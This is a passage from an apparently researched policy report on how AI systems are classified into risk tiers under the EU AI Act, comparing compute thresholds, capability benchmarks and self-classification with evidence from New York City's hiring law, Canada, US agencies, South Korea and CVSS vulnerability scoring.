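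It would be more useful to ask which mailboxes and databases the agent can open and which actions it can take without approval. For example, an agent without access to job applications cannot rank them. But the customer often sets these permissions, so the provider could classify only particular configurations, such as one with no access to personnel files.

More official guidance on agents seems unlikely to come soon. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Act Advisory Forum was still discussing whether to make agents one of its work streams when it met on 16 November 2026.

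### Separate duties for the model underneath

The rules on intended purpose and Article 25 concern finished systems. The Act also regulates the general-purpose models inside them, whatever their eventual use. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes two groups of models, using the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, in their training:

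| Group | Which models belong to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Models that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Models presumed to belong above 10²⁵ FLOP, and others that meet the legal criteria | The duties above, plus notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, reporting incidents and cybersecurity |

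These duties have applied since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

A model's group does not determine the tier of a system built on it. A tool for writing adverts stays in the transparency tier even if it runs on the most capable model, and a program that ranks applicants is high-risk even if it runs on a tiny one. The model chapter adds a layer of protection, but the provider cannot use it to determine the office assistant's tier.

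### How well a compute threshold works

Training compute is much easier to determine than an intended purpose. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

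which is just below the threshold for systemic risk. With 17 trillion tokens, the figure would be 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply.

Two engineers with the same training records should reach similar estimates of training compute if they share a rule on what counts as training, for example whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data. Even if their estimates differed by 10 percent, they would disagree only about models close to the threshold. No group of raters in the Delft or CSET experiments was nearly that consistent.

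The threshold becomes a weaker guide to risk as developers find ways to get more capability from the same compute. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved each year, a model as capable as a 10²⁵ FLOP model from 2023 would need only 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026, and the presumption would not apply to it. Meanwhile, models above the threshold would become ordinary, and many of their providers would face duties that legislators designed for the most advanced models.

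Both concerns came up in the debate on changing the threshold. DeepSeek's release of an efficient Chinese model led EU policymakers to consider an update in 2025, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, and a way for providers to rebut the presumption.

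A higher threshold would spare the smaller companies but miss more of the efficient models, so no single threshold solves both problems. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by MLex, reported that the Commission planned to prioritise reviewing the threshold that year and put aside the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to an update.

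The Act uses compute as an easy first screen, but classification also depends on a judgement about capabilities. RGPD's *Article 51*, a copy of the legal text, gives two grounds for classifying a model as one with systemic risk: high-impact capabilities, which evaluators establish with suitable technical methods, or a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, so it can add an efficient model that stays below the compute threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities.

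Even a simple number needs checking, because the provider holds the training records. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society organisations, supported by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others, argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify both compute use and evaluation results.

### The measurement error in capability tests

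Testing what a model can do looks more relevant to risk than counting its training operations, but the result depends on how the tester designs the tests and combines the scores. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) rated 18 models with 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The items cover four risks from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. Scores range from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean safer responses.

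The researchers reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated workplace scenario. They then scored models either on the average of all their responses or on their worst response to each item. Switching from the average to the worst response lowered scores by 14 to 37 points. Judging from the published grades, each of the index's 15 grade bands appears to be about 7 points wide, so the switch lowers a model by at least two grades and sometimes more than five.

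Both methods are valid. An average shows how a model usually behaves, while the worst case is more useful if the concern is an attacker who keeps trying different wordings. If a law set a cut-off at 60 points without specifying the method, it would be unclear how to classify many models.

Careless grading does not explain most of this variation. Two language models scored the free-text responses, and they agreed with human graders (kappa between 0.78 and 0.82) about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Those values meet Krippendorff's lower threshold and are around his upper one, although he set the thresholds for alpha, not kappa. The rewording was less dependable. In a blind check, a human rater found that 83 percent of the sampled rewordings and scenarios tested the same harm as the original item.

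The index also mixes two things that a law would need to separate. Its benchmarks mostly measure whether a model behaves safely, and a weak model that agrees to every harmful request may do less damage than a capable one that occasionally gives in. Emmerson and colleagues therefore let users combine the safety score s with a capability score c:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

The weight w runs from 0, where only safety counts, to 1, where only capability does. Two invented models show how much can depend on it:

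| | Safety score | Capability score | Result at w = 0 | Result at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80 | 70 | 80 | 49 |
| Model Y | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Model X looks safer when only behaviour counts, but Model Y looks safer when capability is given equal weight. No experiment can show which weight is right, because the choice is a judgement about how much a capable model's rare failures matter. The AI Act refers to "high-impact capabilities", which suggests giving capability a large weight, but it does not specify how large.

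People who read such ratings may also trust them too much. In a survey of 21 users of the index, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. Emmerson and colleagues say that the index is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance.

### Classifying each deployment

An alternative is to classify each customer's use of a general assistant rather than the assistant itself. A retailer knows whether its personnel department uses the assistant to rank applicants, and a benefits office knows whether its officials ask it for recommendations, so neither has to guess how strangers will use the product.

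If the assistant had 10,000 business customers with three uses each, classifying every use separately would take 30,000 decisions instead of one. Even a 10 percent error rate would mean 3,000 wrong classifications. Participants in Delft who worked from the legal text misclassified about a third of the obvious cases, and many customers would know less about the Act than those participants did. If the provider classified the assistant as a whole, it could make only one mistake, but that mistake would affect every customer.

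Most of the 30,000 decisions would be easy, so a few factual questions could settle them. A customer could say whether anyone will use the output to choose, score or assess individual people, and whether a failure could endanger health or safety. A customer using the system to write product descriptions would answer no to both. Only customers who answered yes to either question, or who did not know, would go on to a full questionnaire or a lawyer.

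Such a screen depends on someone reporting each new use. An employee can put a general assistant to a new use in a minute, without buying or installing anything, so a company's list of uses from January may be out of date by February. Authorities would also find it much harder to check thousands of customers than one provider.

### The case for tiers based on use

For decisions about people, use is still the best available basis for assigning risk tiers. A rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether a general assistant, a specialised program or a simple scoring formula produced the ranking. Tiers based on training compute or capability tests would miss the scoring formula, although a bank could use it to turn down thousands of borrowers. Tiers based on use also put competing products under the same rules. Otherwise, a company that sells recruitment software would have to meet duties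 that the seller of a general assistant could avoid, even if the assistant produced the same ranking.

Many of the high-risk duties also make little sense without a specific use. A provider can test how accurately a program predicts job performance and whether its training data represent the people who apply. Accuracy and representative data are hard to define for an assistant that also writes poems and summarises contracts. Under the Commission's default rule, a provider whose assistant is high-risk because it excluded no uses would have to demonstrate compliance for recruitment, benefits, education and other listed uses together. Most providers will probably exclude those uses instead, and Article 25 will then move the duties to their customers.

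Use-based tiers also miss some dangers, such as a person asking a model for help with a cyberattack. No provider would list that purpose in its documentation, and the harm can occur whether or not the model has a use listed in Annex III. This is a good reason to regulate the most capable models separately, as the Act does, but it does not weaken the case for tiers in hiring or lending.

The more serious objection concerns the personnel officer with the CVs. A tier based on use protects applicants only if someone notices that a new use has begun and classifies it. A company can do this when it decides to build or buy specialised software, but staff can put a general assistant to a new use without any such decision. The provider could partly make up for this by asking users who paste in several CVs whether they are assessing other people for a job. Some users would lie or click past the question,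 and a career adviser would find it a nuisance, but the personnel officer would at least learn that the question matters.

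## Self-classification in operation

The personnel officer who pasted CVs into a general assistant had never thought about risk tiers. A company that sells hiring software has more reason to, because a high tier costs it money. When such a company classifies its own product, it saves money by choosing a low tier.

### When a low tier pays

In purely financial terms, putting a high-risk system in a lower tier pays when

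compliance cost saved > chance of detection × penalty.

A 2021 estimate put the first-year cost of the AI Act's high-risk duties at €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm with 50 employees. The cost may now be lower, because the European Union's July 2026 amendment lets all small and medium-sized firms, not just the very smallest, use a simplified quality management system.

Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's duties. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendment extended this lower limit to somewhat larger companies. A 50-person firm with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks a fine of at most €300,000, and one with a turnover of €40 million at most €1.2 million.

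| Chance of detection | Expected fine at €10 million turnover | Expected fine at €40 million turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €3,000 | €12,000 |
| 5% | €15,000 | €60,000 |
| 10% | €30,000 | €120,000 |
| 20% | €60,000 | €240,000 |
| 50% | €150,000 | €600,000 |

For the firm with the smaller turnover, every expected fine in the table is below the lowest estimate of compliance costs. Even if detection were certain, the maximum fine would be less than the highest estimate. For the other firm, under-classification stops saving money at a detection rate of 18 to 27 percent, depending on the compliance cost. These figures assume the maximum fine, which an authority might not impose for a first offence.

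The formula ignores the fact that a firm that gets caught must still bring its system into compliance, so it loses the saving and pays the fine as well. If C is the compliance cost and F the fine, under-classification then saves money on average only when the chance of detection is below C / (C + F). This threshold is 42 to 52 percent for the first firm and 15 to 21 percent for the second. Lost customers and damages claims would lower it further.

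By contrast, a company with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of €60 million, so even a 1 percent chance of detection costs it €600,000 on average. The Act's fines therefore deter large companies much more than small ones, although rejection by a small vendor's software harms an applicant just as much.

Few managers make this calculation explicitly, and many obey the law without asking what they could save. Some companies do more than the law demands. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, gives several reasons for this: caution about a new law's scope, concern for reputation, and auditors who sell their services to firms that do not need them. The calculation shows how strong the temptation is, but records from working schemes are needed to find out how many companies give in to it.

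### Gaming and honest error

A provider can game a questionnaire by choosing answers for the tier they produce. It might state a narrower purpose on the form than its sales team gives to customers, or name a human decision-maker who in practice approves every recommendation. It can also divide one product into modules and classify each separately. The European Commission's draft guidelines reject several of these tactics, but an authority has to examine the product and its sales materials to detect them.

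A provider can also avoid learning the facts. Wright and colleagues call this deliberate ignorance, and explain that firms that could face legal claims have an interest in preventing research that might support those claims. For example, a vendor that never asks how its customers use a ranking feature can truthfully write "not known" on a form.

Gaming and honest error can produce identical questionnaire answers. The product manager who classified the shift-planning software from its brochure made an honest mistake, but a colleague who gave the same answers while knowing about the attendance records would have been gaming the questionnaire. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need other evidence, such as an internal email about avoiding the high-risk tier or an earlier version of the form that gave a higher risk tier.

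A lean toward low tiers across many forms can also suggest gaming, which only moves systems down, whereas honest errors would put some too high. This is only weak evidence, because the structure of the Article 6(3) exemption pushes honest errors downward too.

Wright and colleagues note that measurements become less reliable near a threshold that decides what happens next. If a questionnaire produced many scores just below a cut-off and hardly any just above it, that would be better evidence of deliberate misclassification, because honest error would be unlikely to explain the pattern.

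### What a provider must do to claim the EU exemption

A provider claiming an exemption must document the claim, register the system and hand over its assessment on request. These duties make a false claim riskier because someone can later compare the provider's stated reasons with the product.

A provider that intends to deceive is safer claiming that its software is not on the Annex III list at all, because that claim requires no assessment or database entry.

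According to the current text of the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the database entry for an exempt system contains:

- the provider's name and contact details, and those of any representative
- the system's trade name
- its intended purpose
- the condition or conditions of the exemption that the provider relies on
- its status, such as on the market or recalled.

Until July 2026 the Act also required a short summary of the grounds for considering the system exempt and a list of the member states where it was available. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces both requirements from the original text.

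### The dispute over registration

The two deletions were a compromise. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed to abolish the registration requirement for exempt systems. Providers would still have had to document their assessments, but nobody outside the company would have known the assessments existed.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, welcomed the proposal as relief from a disproportionate burden on a vast number of businesses, because the systems concerned pose no significant risk. Many of these businesses would be small, and a company that uses AI only to sort documents into folders may reasonably question why it has to appear in a database of high-risk AI.

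In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to abolishing registration, warning that this would make providers much less accountable and encourage them to claim the exemption "without critical analysis". They argued that registration lets the public see why a provider considers its system harmless, lets potential customers check the claim before buying, and exposes the provider to criticism if the claim is bad.

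Parliament and Council kept the registration duty. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks changes in technology policy. A recital of the European Union's amending regulation describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, and the shorter entry as more proportionate.

The EDPB and EDPS had the better argument about registration. The law firm assumes that exempt systems pose no significant risk, but that is the provider's own conclusion, and registration exists so that others can question it. The saving would also have been modest, because a provider that has already written an assessment can fill in a short form quickly.

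The same reasoning counts against deleting the summary of grounds. The entry for a CV search tool might now state only that the tool helps recruiters find information and performs a preparatory task. A summary could have revealed that the tool ranks candidates by how well they match the job, which would have prompted an authority to ask about profiling. Providers might have written vague summaries, but authorities could have used that vagueness to decide which systems to examine. Without the list of member states, an official in Portugal also cannot see from the entry whether anyone sells the system there.

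### Review by authorities and fines

The European Commission's *Article 80* sets out the procedure for correcting a wrong exemption. If a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think a supposedly exempt system is high-risk, it must evaluate the system using the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. This gives providers a practical reason to follow the guidelines, even though they are not binding.

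If the authority concludes that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply and can set a deadline. The provider must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, and the authority informs other countries if people use the system there. A provider that does not correct the problem may have to withdraw the system.

Article 80 provides for fines if a provider misses the deadline or misclassified its system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it on time faces neither fine. This is fair and encourages providers to cooperate, but it gives a dishonest provider the obvious defence of claiming an honest mistake.

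Suppose an authority detects 10 percent of deliberate misclassifications and can prove the motive in half of the cases it detects. The expected fine for the firm with a turnover of €40 million then falls from €120,000 to €60,000. Vaguer rules make it easier to present a deliberate misclassification as a reasonable reading. An authority could argue that the firm also breached its ordinary duties while the system was on the market, which Article 99 covers separately. But a provider with a plausible legal argument would probably contest the fine.

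Article 99(4) of the Act doesn't expressly list failure to register an exempt system as an infringement. The penalty seems to depend on each country's rules, so it may vary across the EU.

The Commission's AI Office takes the place of the national authority for many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office can demand information, carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover per day. It must also publish its decisions, including company names and any penalties. Other providers could learn from these decisions how officials apply the classification rules.

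The amendment also clarified how bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents about an AI system through the market surveillance authority. An equality body that receives complaints about a hiring program could request these documents to find out how the provider classified the program.

No provider has yet had to go through these checks, so evidence on how self-classification works in practice must come from outside the EU.

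### New York City's hiring law

The most informative record comes from New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023. It covers automated employment decision tools, which use machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

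The law has no tiers, but employers face a similar decision about whether it applies to them. As DLA Piper explains in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on its output alone
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement.

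Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. If one counts the software's score as 40 percent of its decision and an interview as 30 percent, the law applies. If the other counts the score as 40 percent and the interview as 45 percent, the law doesn't apply, provided that employer never uses the score to overrule people. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and a recruiter who reads the score before the interview may not know how much the score influenced the result.

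In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. The students searched as a determined job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked all the students' findings.

| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
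| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample may overstate how common the reports were, because the researchers drew it from a list that included employers they already knew had published one. The sample came mainly from organisations that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

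A later count was also low. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) put the number of companies with audits at around 25 and reported that the city had taken no enforcement action.

### Why a missing report proves little

It is tempting to conclude that 95 percent of the employers in the Cornell sample ignored the law. Wright and colleagues reject that conclusion and call the situation "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a report has broken the law. They list seven possible explanations, which have different legal consequences:

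| Why no document turned up | Breach of the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Probably, but not deliberately |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if the decision is wrong |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Probably, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but withholds the results to limit legal risk | Yes, deliberately |
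| It sends its notices to candidates by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has published the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

The data don't show how many of the 391 employers use covered tools, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate. If 10 percent use them, about 39 should have published a report, and the 18 reports would mean that almost half complied. If 50 percent use them, the rate would be about 9 percent.

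Some employers may have complied by no longer using the tools. Columbia News Service reported that the law had led some New York employers to avoid them, even without enforcement. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city. Such decisions lower the number of reports even if no employer is gaming the law.

Employers' explanations show how much depends on self-classification. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, but the students also found companies that told applicants they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the law. One employer published a bias audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

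Some evidence suggests that employers withheld unfavourable results. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by US employment lawyers, a group's selection rate warrants investigation if it is below 80 percent of the most successful group's rate. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but people who worked in the audit industry told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market, possibly most, fell below that level. Several audit providers also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then did not publish it.

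One employer had removed its report from its website before the Cornell study began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, in which case it would no longer have needed to publish a report. It did not reply when the researchers asked.

Publishing a bad audit result can cost an employer more than violating Local Law 144. The fine is $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. An audit that shows a large racial difference could help applicants bring a discrimination case that costs much more. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the legal risk of publishing a bad result comes entirely from other laws. For such an employer, the saving in the incentive formula includes the cost of the lawsuits it hopes to avoid as well as the cost of the audit.

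### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints. The auditors made test calls to the city's public hotline, and according to DLA Piper, 75 percent of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

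Few applicants can complain. Someone rejected after screening by a covered tool may not know that the employer used it, particularly if the employer has decided that the law does not apply and sends no notice. The department therefore had little reason to take a low number of complaints as a sign of good compliance.

The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 potential ones, involving the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who did them and how the companies published the results. According to the Comptroller, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

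The comparison shows how much an authority can miss even when it has the documents. These 17 problems do not show that employers wrongly placed themselves outside the law, because all 32 companies had published an audit and so had at least acted as if the law covered them. Companies that had decided the law did not cover them had nothing for the auditors to review.

If all 17 potential problems were real, the department caught at most one in 17. At that rate, the European firm with a turnover of €40 million would face an expected fine of about €71,000, far below its compliance cost, even if an authority reviewed every system in the database. EU authorities may well do better than New York's department, but they will start from a short database entry, while the department had full summaries of bias audits.

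The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and strengthen its reviews of audits. It refused to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, the two steps that would have done most to reveal employers that had wrongly excluded themselves.

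New York City also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use. Another state audit criticised this reliance, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesman pointed out that the annual report in March had listed a record number of tools. That could mean that agencies had become better at reporting or had bought more software.

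### Canada's published assessments

Canadian federal departments also classify their own systems, using the scored Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and must publish the results. They have no profits to protect and do not face fines like those in the AI Act, but a low impact level still spares them peer review and other work before a launch.

In 2024, when researchers at Western University in Ontario compiled a public register of about 300 uses of AI and automation in Canadian government, departments had published fewer than 20 impact assessments.

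Dividing one number by the other would repeat the mistake that Wright and colleagues warn against, because the duty to complete an assessment covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a benefit. It does not cover research tools or weather-forecasting software, and many older systems also fall outside it. Some departments probably failed to assess systems that they should have, but the two totals cannot show how many.

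Publishing completed forms allows a test for gaming that New York's law does not. Each form shows the raw score, the mitigation score and the individual answers, so a researcher could look for totals just below a cut-off, or for mitigation scores just high enough to earn the 15 percent deduction. The Employment Insurance system with 30 points was far below the next level, so gaming is unlikely in that case. With so few forms, however, a researcher could detect only very crude manipulation.

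A plausible distribution of risk tiers would not prove that the answers are right. A reader can see that a department answered "no" to a question about vulnerable clients, but usually cannot check whether that is true. An auditor would need to complete the form independently for a sample of systems, including some without an assessment, with access to the staff and the software.

### US federal agencies

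The US government asks its agencies to list their uses of AI and identify the riskiest ones. Since April 2025 these have been classed as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The White House budget office lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, and an agency can rebut the presumption by documenting why a particular use does not fit the definition. This resembles the EU exemption in that the agency makes the first assessment of its own use.

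The first consolidated inventory for 2024 listed 1,757 uses. Under the previous rules, agencies had classified 227 of them, or 13 percent, as "rights-impacting", "safety-impacting" or both. That share is within the range the European Commission once assumed for high-risk AI, but the definitions differ, and two figures that are untested or come from interested parties could agree and still be wrong.

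The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined earlier inventories in December 2023. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had given complete information about each use. The other inventories had gaps or mistakes, and some included software that was not AI. In a separate audit of the Department of Homeland Security, the GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses in the department's inventory was not AI.

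An agency gains nothing by listing ordinary software as AI, so these mistakes suggest carelessness or confusion about the definition. The same agency can just as easily overlook a system that belongs on the list, so an authority should not assume that every missing entry was left out on purpose.

The 13 percent figure is based on agencies' own labels for the uses they reported, so it leaves out systems that they forgot or chose not to list in their inventories. In its audits, the GAO checked whether entries were complete and whether the software was AI, but it did not reclassify a random sample of uses to find out how often agencies had chosen too low a category.

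### Official confirmation in South Korea

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, a company must assess whether its own product is "high-impact" AI. This category covers listed fields such as health care, energy, hiring and loan decisions. If the company is still unsure, it can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm the product's status. The ministry normally has 30 days to reply and can extend that period.

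Confirmation works well for companies that are honestly unsure how their system should be classified. The maker of a CV search tool could describe how it orders candidates and get an answer from the authority that enforces the law, instead of paying a lawyer to guess it. If the ministry published its reasons, other companies could compare their products with those it had ruled on, and researchers would have reference labels with more authority than one expert's opinion.

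The European Commission suggests in its draft guidelines that providers unsure of a system's tier ask the AI Act service desk or a market surveillance authority. However, the Act has no procedure that ends in a formal decision on the tier.

The Korean procedure does less to prevent gaming, because asking the ministry for a decision is voluntary. A company that expects an unwelcome answer can skip the request and rely on its own assessment. A company that does ask writes the description on which officials base their decision, so it can leave out the same facts it would leave out of a questionnaire. The ministry can reduce this problem by asking for technical documents or a demonstration, though that takes time and staff.

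Early experience provides little evidence of how well confirmation works. When the law took effect, the ministry indicated that practically the only existing products it considered high-impact were cars that drive themselves without a person ready to take over. Few companies have a reason to request confirmation under such a narrow reading. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine of 30 million won (less than €20,000) is small compared with most companies' compliance costs.

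Compulsory confirmation would cover companies that avoid asking, but officials would have to decide on every product in the listed fields. If 5,000 products a year needed confirmation and each took an official two days, the work would take about 45 full-time staff, assuming 220 working days a year. A government could reduce the burden by requiring confirmation only when a company wants to treat a product in a listed field as low-risk. This would still cover the companies with the most to gain from a low tier, and companies that accepted the high-impact duties could go ahead without waiting.

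## Evidence from older classification schemes in other fields

Software security, video games, phone apps and medical devices all have schemes that use forms or written rules to sort products into categories. Some have run long enough for researchers to check the results, which is not yet possible for the AI Act. Research on one scheme has also measured whether the same person gives the same answer twice, which studies of AI classification mostly have not done.

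### The same rater, nine months later

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of security flaws in software. The rater answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and how much confidential data the attack would expose. A fixed formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which corresponds to one of five levels, from "none" to "critical".

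Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four flaws each from short descriptions. They had used it for an average of 6.5 years. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same flaws again, along with two new ones.

| Flaw | Repeat ratings | Same level | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page that runs an attacker's stored code | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
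| Server that reveals its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Adobe Acrobat flaw triggered by a malicious PDF | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protection for a login cookie | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 118 | 67 | 24 | 27 |

Participants chose a different level in 51 of the 118 repeat ratings (43 percent), and 68 percent of participants changed at least one of their two ratings. That is about the share expected if each rating had an independent 43 percent chance of changing (1 − 0.57² ≈ 0.68), so the inconsistency seems to be spread across most raters rather than confined to a few careless ones. Ratings rose about as often as they fell, as one would expect from people with nothing to gain from a higher or lower rating.

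The 43 percent figure probably overstates how often CVSS ratings change. The researchers chose two of the four flaws because people had disagreed about them in the first survey. Each of the other two is the absence of a safeguard, which some participants did not consider a vulnerability. CVSS also has four boundaries between levels, whereas a provider using the AI Act mostly worries about the one between high-risk and everything below it.

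Still, these were professionals using a familiar tool. A company could run the same test cheaply by asking a compliance officer to reclassify ten systems after some months, without the earlier forms. Any system the officer classifies differently the second time needs a second opinion.

### Factual questions that divide people

Participants disagreed even on whether an attack needs a user to do something, a CVSS question that sounds factual. For the web page with stored code, the victim only has to visit the page, and 58 percent of participants said this counts as user interaction. The official examples also count it, but the other 42 percent had a reasonable argument, since the victim does nothing unusual.

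Participants had even more trouble with "scope", which is whether a flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component's own security boundary. On each of five flaws, about 60 percent said no and 40 percent said yes, so two people picked at random would agree about 52 percent of the time. The correct answer was yes for two of the flaws and no for three, but participants' answers hardly varied with the flaw they were rating.

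This qualifies the case for replacing legal questions with factual ones in AI questionnaires. A question such as "Does the software use declined shifts?" works only if the form also specifies whether a worker's standing refusal of Saturday shifts counts. The official CVSS documents had already settled whether visiting a page counts, but about 30 percent of participants had never read them.

Participants who consulted those documents while scoring did better, as did those who correctly answered separate questions about the guidance. Years of experience with CVSS and self-rated knowledge of the documents made no measurable difference. All the personal factors together explained only about 12 percent of the variation in accuracy, so Wunder and colleagues mainly blame the questions and the documentation. They recommend putting better guidance into the online calculator, which 77 percent of participants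 used. For an AI Act form, that would mean showing the Commission's closest examples beside each question.

### Organisations that score the same flaw

Later research compares official scores instead of survey answers. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, studied about 44,000 flaws that had scores from both the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and another authorised organisation, often the company that makes the software. The two scores differed for about 61 percent of the flaws.

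The researchers also checked whether each organisation scored seemingly identical flaws consistently, by grouping flaws with the same description, type of weakness and product. Microsoft gave different answers within 75 of its 159 groups, the NVD within 62 of the same 159, and Cisco within only 4 of 41. Some of these differences are not errors, because companies reuse standard descriptions for flaws that differ in ways the text leaves out.

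Missing information was also a common explanation for the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues discussed with the organisations concerned. Of 12 examples they analysed, five involved descriptions with too little detail and five involved facts that only one side had. In some cases both scores were right, because one vendor shipped the software with a protective setting switched on and another did not. An AI system can differ between customers in the same way.

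Software vendors that disagreed with the NVD tended to give higher severity scores, by about 1.2 points, which is the opposite of what we would expect from simple self-interest. Perhaps a vendor loses little by calling a flaw serious once a fix exists, and customers are more likely to install the fix if the score is high. A provider gets no such benefit from putting its own AI system in a high tier.

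Agreement seems to have improved since 2025. The share of scoring organisations that typically differed from the NVD on at least one question fell from 48 to 16 percent, and very short descriptions became rare. However, this comparison counts a flaw as agreed when only the issuing organisation scored it, so part of the improvement could come from flaws the NVD did not score.

Automation has not solved the problem either. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested eight language models on 240 bug reports whose scores the vendors had confirmed. The best prompting method chose the right severity level for 49.6 percent of the reports, ten points more than always choosing the most common level. Additional training of a small model raised accuracy to at most 56.3 percent. The models overestimated severity far more often than they underestimated it, and the study links the errors to how researchers describe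 a flaw's impact. A model that rated hiring software from a sales brochure would probably underestimate the risk.

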